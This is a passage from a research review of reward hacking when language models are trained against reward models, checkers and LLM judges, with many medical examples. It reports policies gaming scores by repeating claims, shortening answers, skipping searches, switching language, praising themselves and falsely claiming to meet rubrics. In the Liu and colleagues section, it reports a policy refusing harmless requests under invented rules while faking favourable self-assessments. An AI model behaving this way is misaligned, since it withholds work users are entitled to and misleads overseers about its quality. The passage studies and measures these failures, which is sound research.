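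Repeating true claims can also inflate a score. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, warns that a penalty based on the share of false claims is open to reward hacking in long answers. If 2 of 10 claims are false, repeating true ones until the answer has 20 claims halves the false share without correcting anything. The model's developers therefore group claims with the same meaning and check one from each group. Precision in DocLens is also a share, so repetition could raise it unless the tool merges duplicates.

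### A reward model trained on psychologists' preferences

A counselling reply can contain no false statement and still be a poor reply, so checking claims is not enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead used a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. If it gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a psychologist prefers the first is

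$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps to write the next reply in a conversation with a patient. They evaluated it with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

The MindEval score peaked early at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over steps 150 to 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. The table also shows a second run, in which the researchers added penalties during training.

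| MindEval criterion | Reward model only, best checkpoint | Reward model only, steps 150–200 | With penalties, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
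| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Most of the overall fall was in how the model spoke to patients. About half came from AI-specific communication, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repetition and templates. Clinical accuracy and competence fell by only 0.12.

The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, and the reward model scored each reply separately, so the policy was not penalized for repeating it across conversations. In one example, a patient said that irritation had "kinda" taken over. The model trained only on the reward model recapped the patient's week at length and listed three exercises to try at a family brunch. The model trained with penalties asked what had happened when the irritation took over.

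Rewards for empathy have led to similar behaviour. Early in training, *Doctor-R1* (2025), a model for medical consultations, repeated empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. Its developers reviewed about 50 high-reward conversations a day to catch such problems. *Echo-N1* (2025), on empathetic dialogue, reports severe reward hacking when training against a reward model that gave a single continuous score. Comparing replies with a reference answer and using only two reward levels made training more robust.

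### Penalties added and retired during training

Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies and looks for undesirable patterns among those that scored above their group's average. It can add one penalty at a time, and a second check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller model then looks for every active pattern in each new reply, and the reward becomes

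$$R = r_{\text{reward model}} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

A difference of 0.5 in the reward model's score corresponds to a predicted preference of 62% to 38%. A pattern that raises the score by less than 0.5 no longer produces a net gain. The system retires a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The system found 20 patterns in the counselling run. They included:

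- telling patients that they had reached an insight before they had said so (added at step 5)
- asking several questions at once (step 37)
- opening with filler such as "Nice" (step 47)
- offering a choice between two options instead of an open question (step 97)
- explaining the science of a symptom when the patient hadn't asked (step 102)
- reassuring patients that an exercise wouldn't be a burden before they had agreed to try it (step 167).

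Some rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps, and the system retired their penalties. Several common ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed active. On new conversations, more than 90% of replies from the model trained with the reward model alone showed at least one of the 20 patterns, and the average was over four per reply. The model trained with penalties averaged below two.

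The reward model's average score over the last 50 steps was slightly lower with penalties (0.92 compared with 1.00), but the MindEval score was 0.45 higher. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and judged MindEval, so the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations. The advantage was 0.46 with one and 0.64 with the other.

Part of this advantage could still arise because the penalties and MindEval target similar faults. The instructions for proposing penalties mention long replies, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults, and MindEval marks down verbose or formulaic communication. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would also have avoided much of the loss. The late checkpoints with penalties scored 0.15 higher overall than that checkpoint and only 0.07 higher on clinical accuracy and competence. However, a team would need a separate test to identify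 the best checkpoint.

Two other remedies didn't stop the reward hacking. In one, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so the reward model had the policy's earlier replies as input. The MindEval score still rose and then fell. In the other, the researchers expanded the reward model's 30,000 training examples with about 15,000 pairs of replies that illustrated the patterns. The reward model's accuracy on test preferences barely changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%). The MindEval score of a new policy trained against it also began to fall, and the penalties that Dynalize found in a separate run with this reward model were mostly different from the earlier ones.

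The researchers repeated the main comparison on short stories, again with a preference reward model. Without penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and averaged 56.0 late in training, compared with 60.8 with penalties. Almost every story written without penalties ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning changed too, although the reward model scored only the stories. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Rewarding the final text can therefore make a model's reasoning more repetitive as well.

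### How far clinicians agree on a good reply

The counselling results depend on MindEval's ratings, and even specialists differ over what makes a good reply. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmark's judge with four psychologists who rated the same conversations. The rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge and each psychologist, and from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists. When two models spoke with the same simulated patient, the judge and the psychologists' average agreed on which did better 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge was about as consistent with the psychologists as they were with one another, but Baldo and colleagues used different judges.

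Psychiatrists disagreed even more in a study of safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI replies on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another tried to keep the patient engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture.

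More ratings would average out random mistakes, but not differences between the psychiatrists' approaches. A reward model trained on their average ratings could reward compromises that fit none of those approaches. A team would have to decide which approach its counselling model should follow before it could tell whether the model had improved.

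## Checkers that supply the reward and checkers that do not

A team that trains against one checker can have another score the results, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their cross-family panel. If the outside checker measures a smaller gain, the policy may have exploited the training checker, or the two checkers may read the same text differently for reasons unrelated to training. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility by having several checkers read the same saved outputs in more than one format.

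### A checklist written without seeing the sentence

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from one chest X-ray. For each finding, the model states whether it is present and on which side, and adds a short note. It can leave findings out. A checking model then reads the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No pleural effusion", and accepts or rejects the sentence. The checklist model fills in the checklist without seeing this sentence. The checking model does not see the image, so the image can affect the verdict only through the checklist.

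The reward for a checklist was 1 if the verdict matched the image's label and 0 otherwise. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, not from the images. Training used GRPO with 16 checklists per image and left the checking model unchanged.

A checker that accepts every sentence is right whenever the sentence is true, even if the checklist is useless. The researchers therefore evaluated the checklists on matched pairs of X-rays. The labels of the two X-rays agree on 11 findings and differ on the one that the sentence describes, so the sentence fits one X-ray and contradicts the other. The score is a pair-level *Youden index*:

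$$Y = \text{share of pairs with both verdicts right} - \text{share of pairs with both verdicts wrong}$$

A checker that accepts everything gets one verdict right and one wrong in every pair, so its Y is 0. If a checker judges ten pairs and gets both verdicts right in three, both wrong in one, and one right in each of the other six, its Y is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

Y can rise even when a checker rejects more true sentences, so the researchers also tracked false alarms, the share of sentences that a checker rejects even though they agree with the label.

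### Three measurements of the same training

Three checkers read the checklists for 273 pairs from new patients. The *training checker* had supplied the reward. The *independent checker* was MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from another family. The *rule-based check* used no language model; it looked up the finding in the checklist and accepted the sentence if the two matched, counting an unmentioned finding as absent.

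Before any checker read the new checklists, the researchers set a criterion for the two checkers not used in training. Y had to rise by at least 5 points, with a 95% interval above zero, and the upper bound on the rise in false alarms could not exceed 5 points. The table averages three training runs and multiplies all figures by 100.

| Checker | Y before training | Gain in Y (95% interval) | Change in false alarms (upper bound) |
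|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 3.3 | 12.6 (6.9 to 18.2) | −2.7 (1.9) |
| Independent checker | 2.2 | 11.8 (5.2 to 18.6) | +3.4 (8.8) |
| Training checker | 4.0 | 6.6 (2.3 to 11.0) | +6.8 (11.2) |

Both outside checkers met the requirement for Y, but only the rule-based check met the false-alarm requirement. On the 237 pairs used during development, neither checker met it. The researchers therefore classify the result as a trade-off.

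The training checker showed the smallest gain, but if the model had been exploiting that checker, its gain would normally be the largest. The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. The checkers also have different ceilings. Checklists written directly from the labels of the development pairs had a Y of 100 on the rule-based check, 68.5 on the training checker and 53.4 on the independent checker. The last two are language models that also check details in the sentence that the labels don't record, such as severity, so they reject some sentences even when the checklist matches the labels exactly.

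### When a checklist leaves a finding out

During training, before the checking model read a checklist, a program put the findings in a fixed order and entered every unmentioned finding as absent. There was therefore no penalty for leaving a finding out, and after training the three models listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 findings, compared with 10.4 before. The figures in the table above come from the checklists as the models wrote them, without the missing findings filled in. The model that listed the fewest findings caused most of the rise in the independent checker's false alarms.

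In one case, the checklist recorded only a widened outline of the heart and central chest, with a note that no other abnormality was visible. Both language models rejected the report sentence "No pleural effusions." because the checklist had no entry for effusion. Both accepted it once the program had entered effusion as absent.

The next table shows the gain in Y when the two models read the same checklists in both formats.

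| Pairs | Checker | Gain, checklists as written | Gain, training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| | Independent checker | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| New patients | Training checker | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| | Independent checker | 12.5 | 9.6 |

On the development pairs, the training format raised the training checker's gain and lowered the independent checker's. In a comparison planned in advance, the two effects differed by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). Neither change was clearly different from zero on its own, but the difference between them was. Entering the absences accounted for 4.6 of the 6.2 points, and the fixed order for the rest. A later comparison on the new patients gave a difference of 7.7 points (2.8 to 12.8).

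The checklist format determines which checker measures the larger gain. The independent checker's gain is almost twice the training checker's when the checklists are scored as written, but smaller when they are in the training format. A team that used only the training format could have mistaken this for exploitation, although the model marked the same findings in both formats. Part of each measured gain therefore depends on how the checker interprets a gap rather than on how well the checklist describes the X-ray.

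Language models vary widely in whether they accept a correct statement that a finding was absent when the checklist doesn't mention it. Vosoughi and colleagues tested eight models on such statements. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1.0% of them, the training checker 64.0%, MedGemma 79.0% and Phi-4-mini 97.0%. Adding the absent findings to the checklist raised acceptance to at least 97% for every model except Gemma-3-4B. But it also made those seven models accept about 90% or more of the incorrect statements of absence, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors.

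MedGemma also more often accepted incorrect statements that a finding was *present* when the completed checklist marked it absent. The rate rose from 24.1% to 39.8%, which may help explain why its measured gain fell.

Even with an added instruction that unlisted findings are absent, the effects on the two checkers differed by 7.4 points on the development pairs. Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model from the same family as the training checker, responded to the formats almost exactly as the training checker did. A team that wants an independent check may therefore gain little from a larger model in the same family.

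The effect may not extend to simpler material. A similar test with everyday photographs showed no clear difference between two checkers. But the models describing the photographs were right about the relevant object about 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### What the checklist model learned

The rule-based check gives the same result in either format, so the gain in its score is the best evidence that the checklists improved. The researchers tested whether the checklists described individual images by shuffling them 200 times among X-rays paired with the same kind of sentence. In all three runs, the real checklists scored higher than every shuffled set.

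The learning was narrow, however. The model marked effusions in 67% of the X-rays labelled as having one, up from 7%, but false positives rose from 1% to 47%. In two runs, it marked an enlarged heart on every X-ray. Tied rewards help explain which findings improved. Between 42% and 48% of the groups for effusion and edema contained both right and wrong verdicts. Only 2% to 4% did for collapsed lungs, lung lesions and fractures, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from for those findings.

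Two other rewards improved the form of the checklists without a detectable improvement in Y. An early version gave malformed checklists a score of 0. The share of invalid checklists fell from 8.4% to 0.4%, and the model learned to list all 12 findings, but the verdicts hardly changed. Another version subtracted up to 0.25 for unmentioned findings. Every checklist became complete, but in one run the model marked a finding as present in 46.3% of the X-rays for which the report correctly said it was absent, compared with 28.2% in the corresponding run without the penalty.

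When the untrained model saw both the sentence and the image and reasoned before answering, it checked reports better than the training checker did with the trained checklists. On the new patients, the untrained model reached a Y of 16.1 with false alarms at 18.6%, while the training checker reached a Y of 10.6 with false alarms at 55.9%.

### A checker that gives nearly every claim the same verdict

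A checker can be accurate on a standard test and still be useless as a reward, because GRPO learns only from differences between samples. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four checkers while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search medical texts and answer questions. Each checker split an answer into claims, much as DocLens does for clinical notes, and labelled each claim as supported, neutral or contradicted by the retrieved text. The reward was

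$$R = B \times (1 + \phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, p_k$$

B is a score from 0 to 1, based mostly on agreement with a reference answer and partly on length up to 80 characters. For each of the K claims, s is 1 if the claim is supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, and p is the checker's confidence. P is a penalty for missing tags or very short answers. Because φ multiplies B, supported claims add little to the reward when the answer doesn't match the reference.

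One checker used Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, and chose each label from the probabilities the model assigned. It labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, so φ was close to 0 for almost every answer and the policy learned only from B and P. A distilled version of Meditron had reached 81.2% accuracy at recognising entailment, but that result did not predict this failure.

Another checker, a much smaller PubMedBERT classifier trained on clinical examples, gave mixed verdicts on the same claims. Ji and colleagues conclude that the collapse is specific to scoring by label probabilities, but their diagnostic test suggests that much of the problem was evidence missing from the checker's input. The software had cut the retrieved text to 256 tokens, and raising the limit to 768 increased the share of claims judged supported from 0% to 35.7% with no change to the scoring method.

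### Three shortcuts with a stronger checker

The collapse did not occur when GPT-4o-mini both extracted and checked the claims, under instructions that discouraged neutral verdicts. But the policy then developed three shortcuts.

The model began by shortening its answers, from an average of 394 characters to 130. If an answer has three supported claims and one contradicted claim, all with a confidence of 1, φ is (3 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.375, so the reward multiplies B by 1.375. Cutting the answer to one supported claim raises the multiplier to 2. When a user asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied in one sentence that it may not, but that the user should avoid eating them. The checker found the reply's only claim supported. A penalty for very short answers brought the average length back up to 216 characters.

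The policy then stopped searching in 98% of samples and answered from memory. A bonus of 0.1 for searching raised the share of samples with a search to 96.6%, but average length fell again, to 141 characters.

When the researchers limited searches and turns according to each question's difficulty, 64.4% of answers came out in Chinese, although the training data was in English. The checker's instructions were designed for English, and it was less likely to mark Chinese answers as "contradicted". Telling the model to respond in English stopped the Chinese answers.

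Ji and colleagues describe each fix as exposing the next shortcut, but their training curves show the same sequence in a run without the fixes. Answers shortened around step 60, searches declined around step 110, and other languages appeared around step 140. The later shortcuts might therefore have developed even without fixes to the earlier ones.

### How much the moderate checker helped

The table compares the trained models on 1,479 questions. BERTScore and F1 measure similarity to reference answers.

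| Checker in the reward | BERTScore | F1 | Claims labelled supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.538 | 0.191 | – |
| Meditron | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0 (80.1 according to GPT-4o-mini) |
| PubMedBERT classifier | 0.600 | 0.215 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini for claims, Meditron for verdicts | 0.565 | 0.186 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini for both | 0.591 | 0.184 | 86.1 |

The classifier did best on both similarity measures, which the researchers attribute to its moderate rate of supported verdicts. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini on BERTScore is only 0.009, from one run of each, and they acknowledge that this could be noise. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.601 with all the fixes in place.

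The Meditron result is a bigger problem for their explanation. Meditron's verdicts contributed almost nothing to the reward, yet the model trained with it had a BERTScore only 0.001 below that of the model trained with the classifier. Most of the improvement over the untrained model must therefore have come from something else, such as the rest of the reward or the requirement that the software could parse the answers. The classifier's result also depended on its weight in the reward. Halving the weight lowered BERTScore to 0.531, below the untrained model's score, and doubling it gave 0.545.

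It is also unclear whether the classifier made the answers better supported. The paper attributes the support rates to GPT-4o-mini in one place but presents the 54.0% as the classifier's judgment in another. If GPT-4o-mini produced all the figures, training with the classifier led to a lower support rate than training with a checker that gave no useful signal. If the classifier produced the 54.0%, that figure isn't comparable with the others.

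A high support rate doesn't always lead to shortcuts either. With a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, the same classifier labelled 85.3% of claims as supported, but the final answers showed no sign of the cascade's end result.

### Looking for exploitation in EvidenceRL

Tamo and colleagues also rewarded support from evidence, and they checked two parts of their reward for exploitation. During training, a program converted each diagnosis name into a vector and counted the diagnosis as correct if its vector was similar enough to that of a reference diagnosis. A policy could exploit this by finding names whose vectors are close to the reference but which mean something else.

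The researchers compared the program's decisions with a language-model judge's on 24,896 pairs from trained models. The judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches the program credited, up from 97.2% for untrained models. Exploitation would have lowered this figure, so the check is convincing for this part of the reward. But a short diagnosis name leaves much less room for exploitation than the paragraphs of reasoning that the grounding reward covered.

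For grounding, the evidence is the smaller gain measured when the second entailment model, DeBERTa, rescored the outputs. By its scores, the share of predictions that were both wrong and contradicted by the patient's record also fell, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. This evidence is weaker because the two entailment models probably share training data and so may make some of the same mistakes. The reward model was trained partly on MultiNLI, a general entailment dataset, and so was the version of DeBERTa that the paper describes.

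Both might also give a high score to reasoning that mostly restates the record, because the record supports such statements even when the diagnosis does not follow from them. The prompt included an instruction to cite exact values from the record, which makes such reasoning likely. A cardiologist could read a sample and judge whether the cited values justified the diagnosis.

In a parallel experiment on bar-exam questions, DeBERTa both supplied the reward and measured the result. The share of one model's correct answers that were supported by a legal passage rose from 32.8% to 67.6%, but the researchers do not report checking this gain with a second scorer.

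### Right answers that earn nothing without support

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, used outside judges and a test of whether the evidence affected the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, write a summary in which each claim cites a retrieved text, and then answer a question. The reward was

$$R = \text{correct} \times \mathbb{1}[F > 0] + 0.5F + 0.2V - 0.1C$$

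F is the average probability, according to an entailment model, that the cited texts support the claims. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, F is −0.5 instead. V is the share of searches that return relevant text, and C is the share of the search budget used.

Leaving V and C aside, a right answer whose claims all score 0.9 earns 1.45. If one claim scores 0.6, the same answer earns −0.25. A wrong answer with well-supported claims earns 0.45, so training favours it over a right answer with one unsupported claim. This reward gives credit for a right answer only when the reasoning has support. Tziakouri and Menolascina did the reverse, giving credit for reasoning only when the answer was right.

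The table compares the full reward with simpler versions. Claims without a citation count as unsupported. The last column measures overlap with the claims physicians said a good summary should contain.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
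| Full reward, but right answers always earn credit | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. This is the opposite of the case where reasoning looks better but accuracy doesn't change. An average of five ratings by GPT-5.5 did not reveal the increase in unsupported claims, because it rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 even as the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. The full reward removed most of the unsupported claims without lowering accuracy.

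Chen and colleagues designed the reward to block three exploits. An answer without a search gets an F of −0.5, so that the policy doesn't avoid contradicting evidence by not searching. Every claim has to pass the threshold, so that well-supported claims can't make up for an invented one. Each search carries a penalty, to discourage the policy from retrieving many texts and citing several for each claim in case one supports it. Removing that penalty raised unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the policy seems to have made little use of this exploit even then.

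These checks are stronger than the rescoring in *EvidenceRL*. GPT-5.5 judged the claims instead of the entailment model that supplied the reward, Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged them, and physicians' verdicts agreed closely with GPT-5.5's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results are also averages over three training runs. However, GPT-5.5 applied the same criterion as the reward, whether each claim's own citation supports it, and a policy could meet that criterion by making only safe, trivial claims. The greater overlap with physicians' claims makes this unlikely.

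Replacing the retrieved texts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by 17 points for the model trained with the full reward and by 5 points for the one rewarded only for correct answers. The first model therefore relied much more on what it retrieved. But the test replaced all the evidence at once, so it can't show whether any particular cited claim influenced the answer.

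## Language-model judges in general writing and chat

A judge's scores can diverge from accuracy outside medicine too. This is easy to measure in school mathematics, because a program can check every answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer GSM8K problems, judge their own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The required format left little room for working out the answer, which kept accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that was correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

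The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of them before training and 92% afterwards, while Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Training instead on exact matches with the solution removed the inflation and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

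The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model wrote out its working and got about 84% of problems right before training, the gap reached only 8.6 points. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted 1.2%. Committing to an answer first requires a problem with a single right answer, which an essay or a chat reply doesn't have.

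*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports similar trouble in chat. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge, the policy learned to write overlong replies, repeat details of the conversation, ask needless questions and offer several replies at once. Better filtering and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits but introduced others. All the habits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had not supplied the reward, so a more capable judge might seem to be the solution.

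### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta, 2026) tested one way to make judges more capable. It used the same kind of design as Gao and colleagues. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, was the "gold-standard" judge and rated answers to general prompts from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to reproduce its ratings.

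Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning on its scores. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold judge rated those models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge's ratings rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's ratings kept rising.

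The table compares several training judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, between each judge and the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
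| 8B, imitating brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 85.99 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed test did not reliably predict how well a judge would perform in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with it received much worse ratings. This is probably because training leads the policy to write kinds of text that the judge can't rate reliably, which is the explanation Gao and colleagues gave for their reward models.

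### High ratings for refusing to answer

Reading the answers casts doubt on the reasoning judges' success. The gold judge's ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues examined 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that all of them used the same strategy. The policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule to justify the refusal, and added text made to look like a favourable assessment of its answer. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy didn't write one, but the gold judge still gave the response 9 out of 9.

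The judge's instructions already required very low marks for answers crafted to obtain a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still missed it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, behind only OpenAI's o3. Its outputs included requirements the user had never set. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and to favour the answer that met them.

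Training with the reasoning judges earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, but if the goal is a useful answer, this is an extreme case of reward hacking, which two judges that supplied no reward during policy training failed to detect. The smaller judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses and misjudged the same answers. But GPT-4.1 had no part in that imitation, so the weakness isn't unique to gpt-oss-120b. The researchers report no human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the slower, earlier rise came from better answers. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

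### Which planted biases the policy found

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, which let them compare its score with a clean score that left out the bonus from those biases. Two of the researchers checked the clean score by grading responses from 24 training steps themselves. Their grades differed from the clean scores by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trained on health questions and on VerInstruct, a collection of general instructions with rubrics. In each domain they planted four biases, which favoured certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. They dated the start of reward hacking to when the average gap between the two scores reached about 0.1 and the favoured feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. A gap of 0.1 means that roughly a fifth of all answers were earning the 0.5 bonus.

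The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. This is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. For example, if a fifth of good answers and a third of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5.

| Domain | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
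| General instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| General instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Did not occur |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Fixed layout | – | Did not occur |

The policy did not exploit two biases, probably because few replies to general instructions end with a blessing and few answers to complex medical questions follow a rigid layout. The researchers suspect that the policy would have found both with longer training.

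Within each domain, hacking started earlier when the odds ratio was higher, but this pattern was less reliable across domains. When the researchers lowered the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3, the words on the health data had a lower odds ratio than the layout on the general instructions (0.79 versus 0.88), yet hacking began earlier for the words (step 133) than for the layout (step 316). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1, so the odds ratio alone can't predict when hacking will start. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the wider problem of predicting exploits before training.

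Habits seemed to spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. The fixed layout spread slowest. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.

A team that relied only on a general benchmark could miss the damage from a planted bias and choose the worse model. On IFBench, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions, the model for general instructions scored 33.3 when trained without a planted bias and 23.7 when trained with the bonus for self-praise. On an earlier version of Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

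Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge used by Arena-Hard may share the planted preference. Another possibility is that the benchmark tests other skills. Scores this low also have little room to fall. The damage was sometimes visible, as self-praise learned on the health data lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5 and the score on a writing benchmark from 4.1 to 3.3.

### Claims of correctness that earn reward

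Policies can also learn to claim that their own answers are good when nobody has deliberately added a bonus for such claims. *OPD Before RL* compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions with rubrics. In one, the model imitates complete answers that a larger model wrote while seeing the rubric. In the other, on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers, and the larger model, which can see the rubric, supplies probabilities for each next token.

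A phrase search looked for mentions of the rubric or claims that the response was correct, complete or long enough. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, it flagged 75.2% of responses from the model prepared by imitation and 1.7% of those from the other model.

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each state of a physical system) under a constraint on how close together certain elements could be. The model prepared by imitation wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer had at least 7,000 words and met the rubric. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model's answer, which contained actual formulas.

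The researchers then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

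Only flagged responses could lose marks, so the imitation-trained model's flagged responses lost about 0.57 each on average. Most of the loss came from the new instructions, as a program that checked the quotations lowered the mean only from 0.422 to 0.404. These errors resemble those on the medical rubrics, where judges credited content that answers only touched on.

The small drop for the other model is weak evidence about whether strict grading is fair to good answers, because almost none of its responses were regraded. In a separate, more informative test, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to a set of new science questions under similar rules. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.829 with on-policy distillation, 0.815 with imitation and 0.651 with reinforcement learning alone. The judge and the questions differ, so 0.815 isn't comparable with 0.404, but the model still seems to have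 learned some science from imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

The claims may have come from the imitated answers. The larger model was told to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but its answers may still have included assurances alongside real content. Reinforcement learning could then have amplified the assurances, which are much easier to write than a derivation.

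Without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy still learned to exploit the judge by writing outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance, and the judge gave the response 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, though it could also flag legitimate step-by-step advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

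This kind of exploitation can also stop further learning. In the run with claims of correctness, all eight responses earned full rubric marks for 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric score couldn't distinguish between them.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind an open-ended answer

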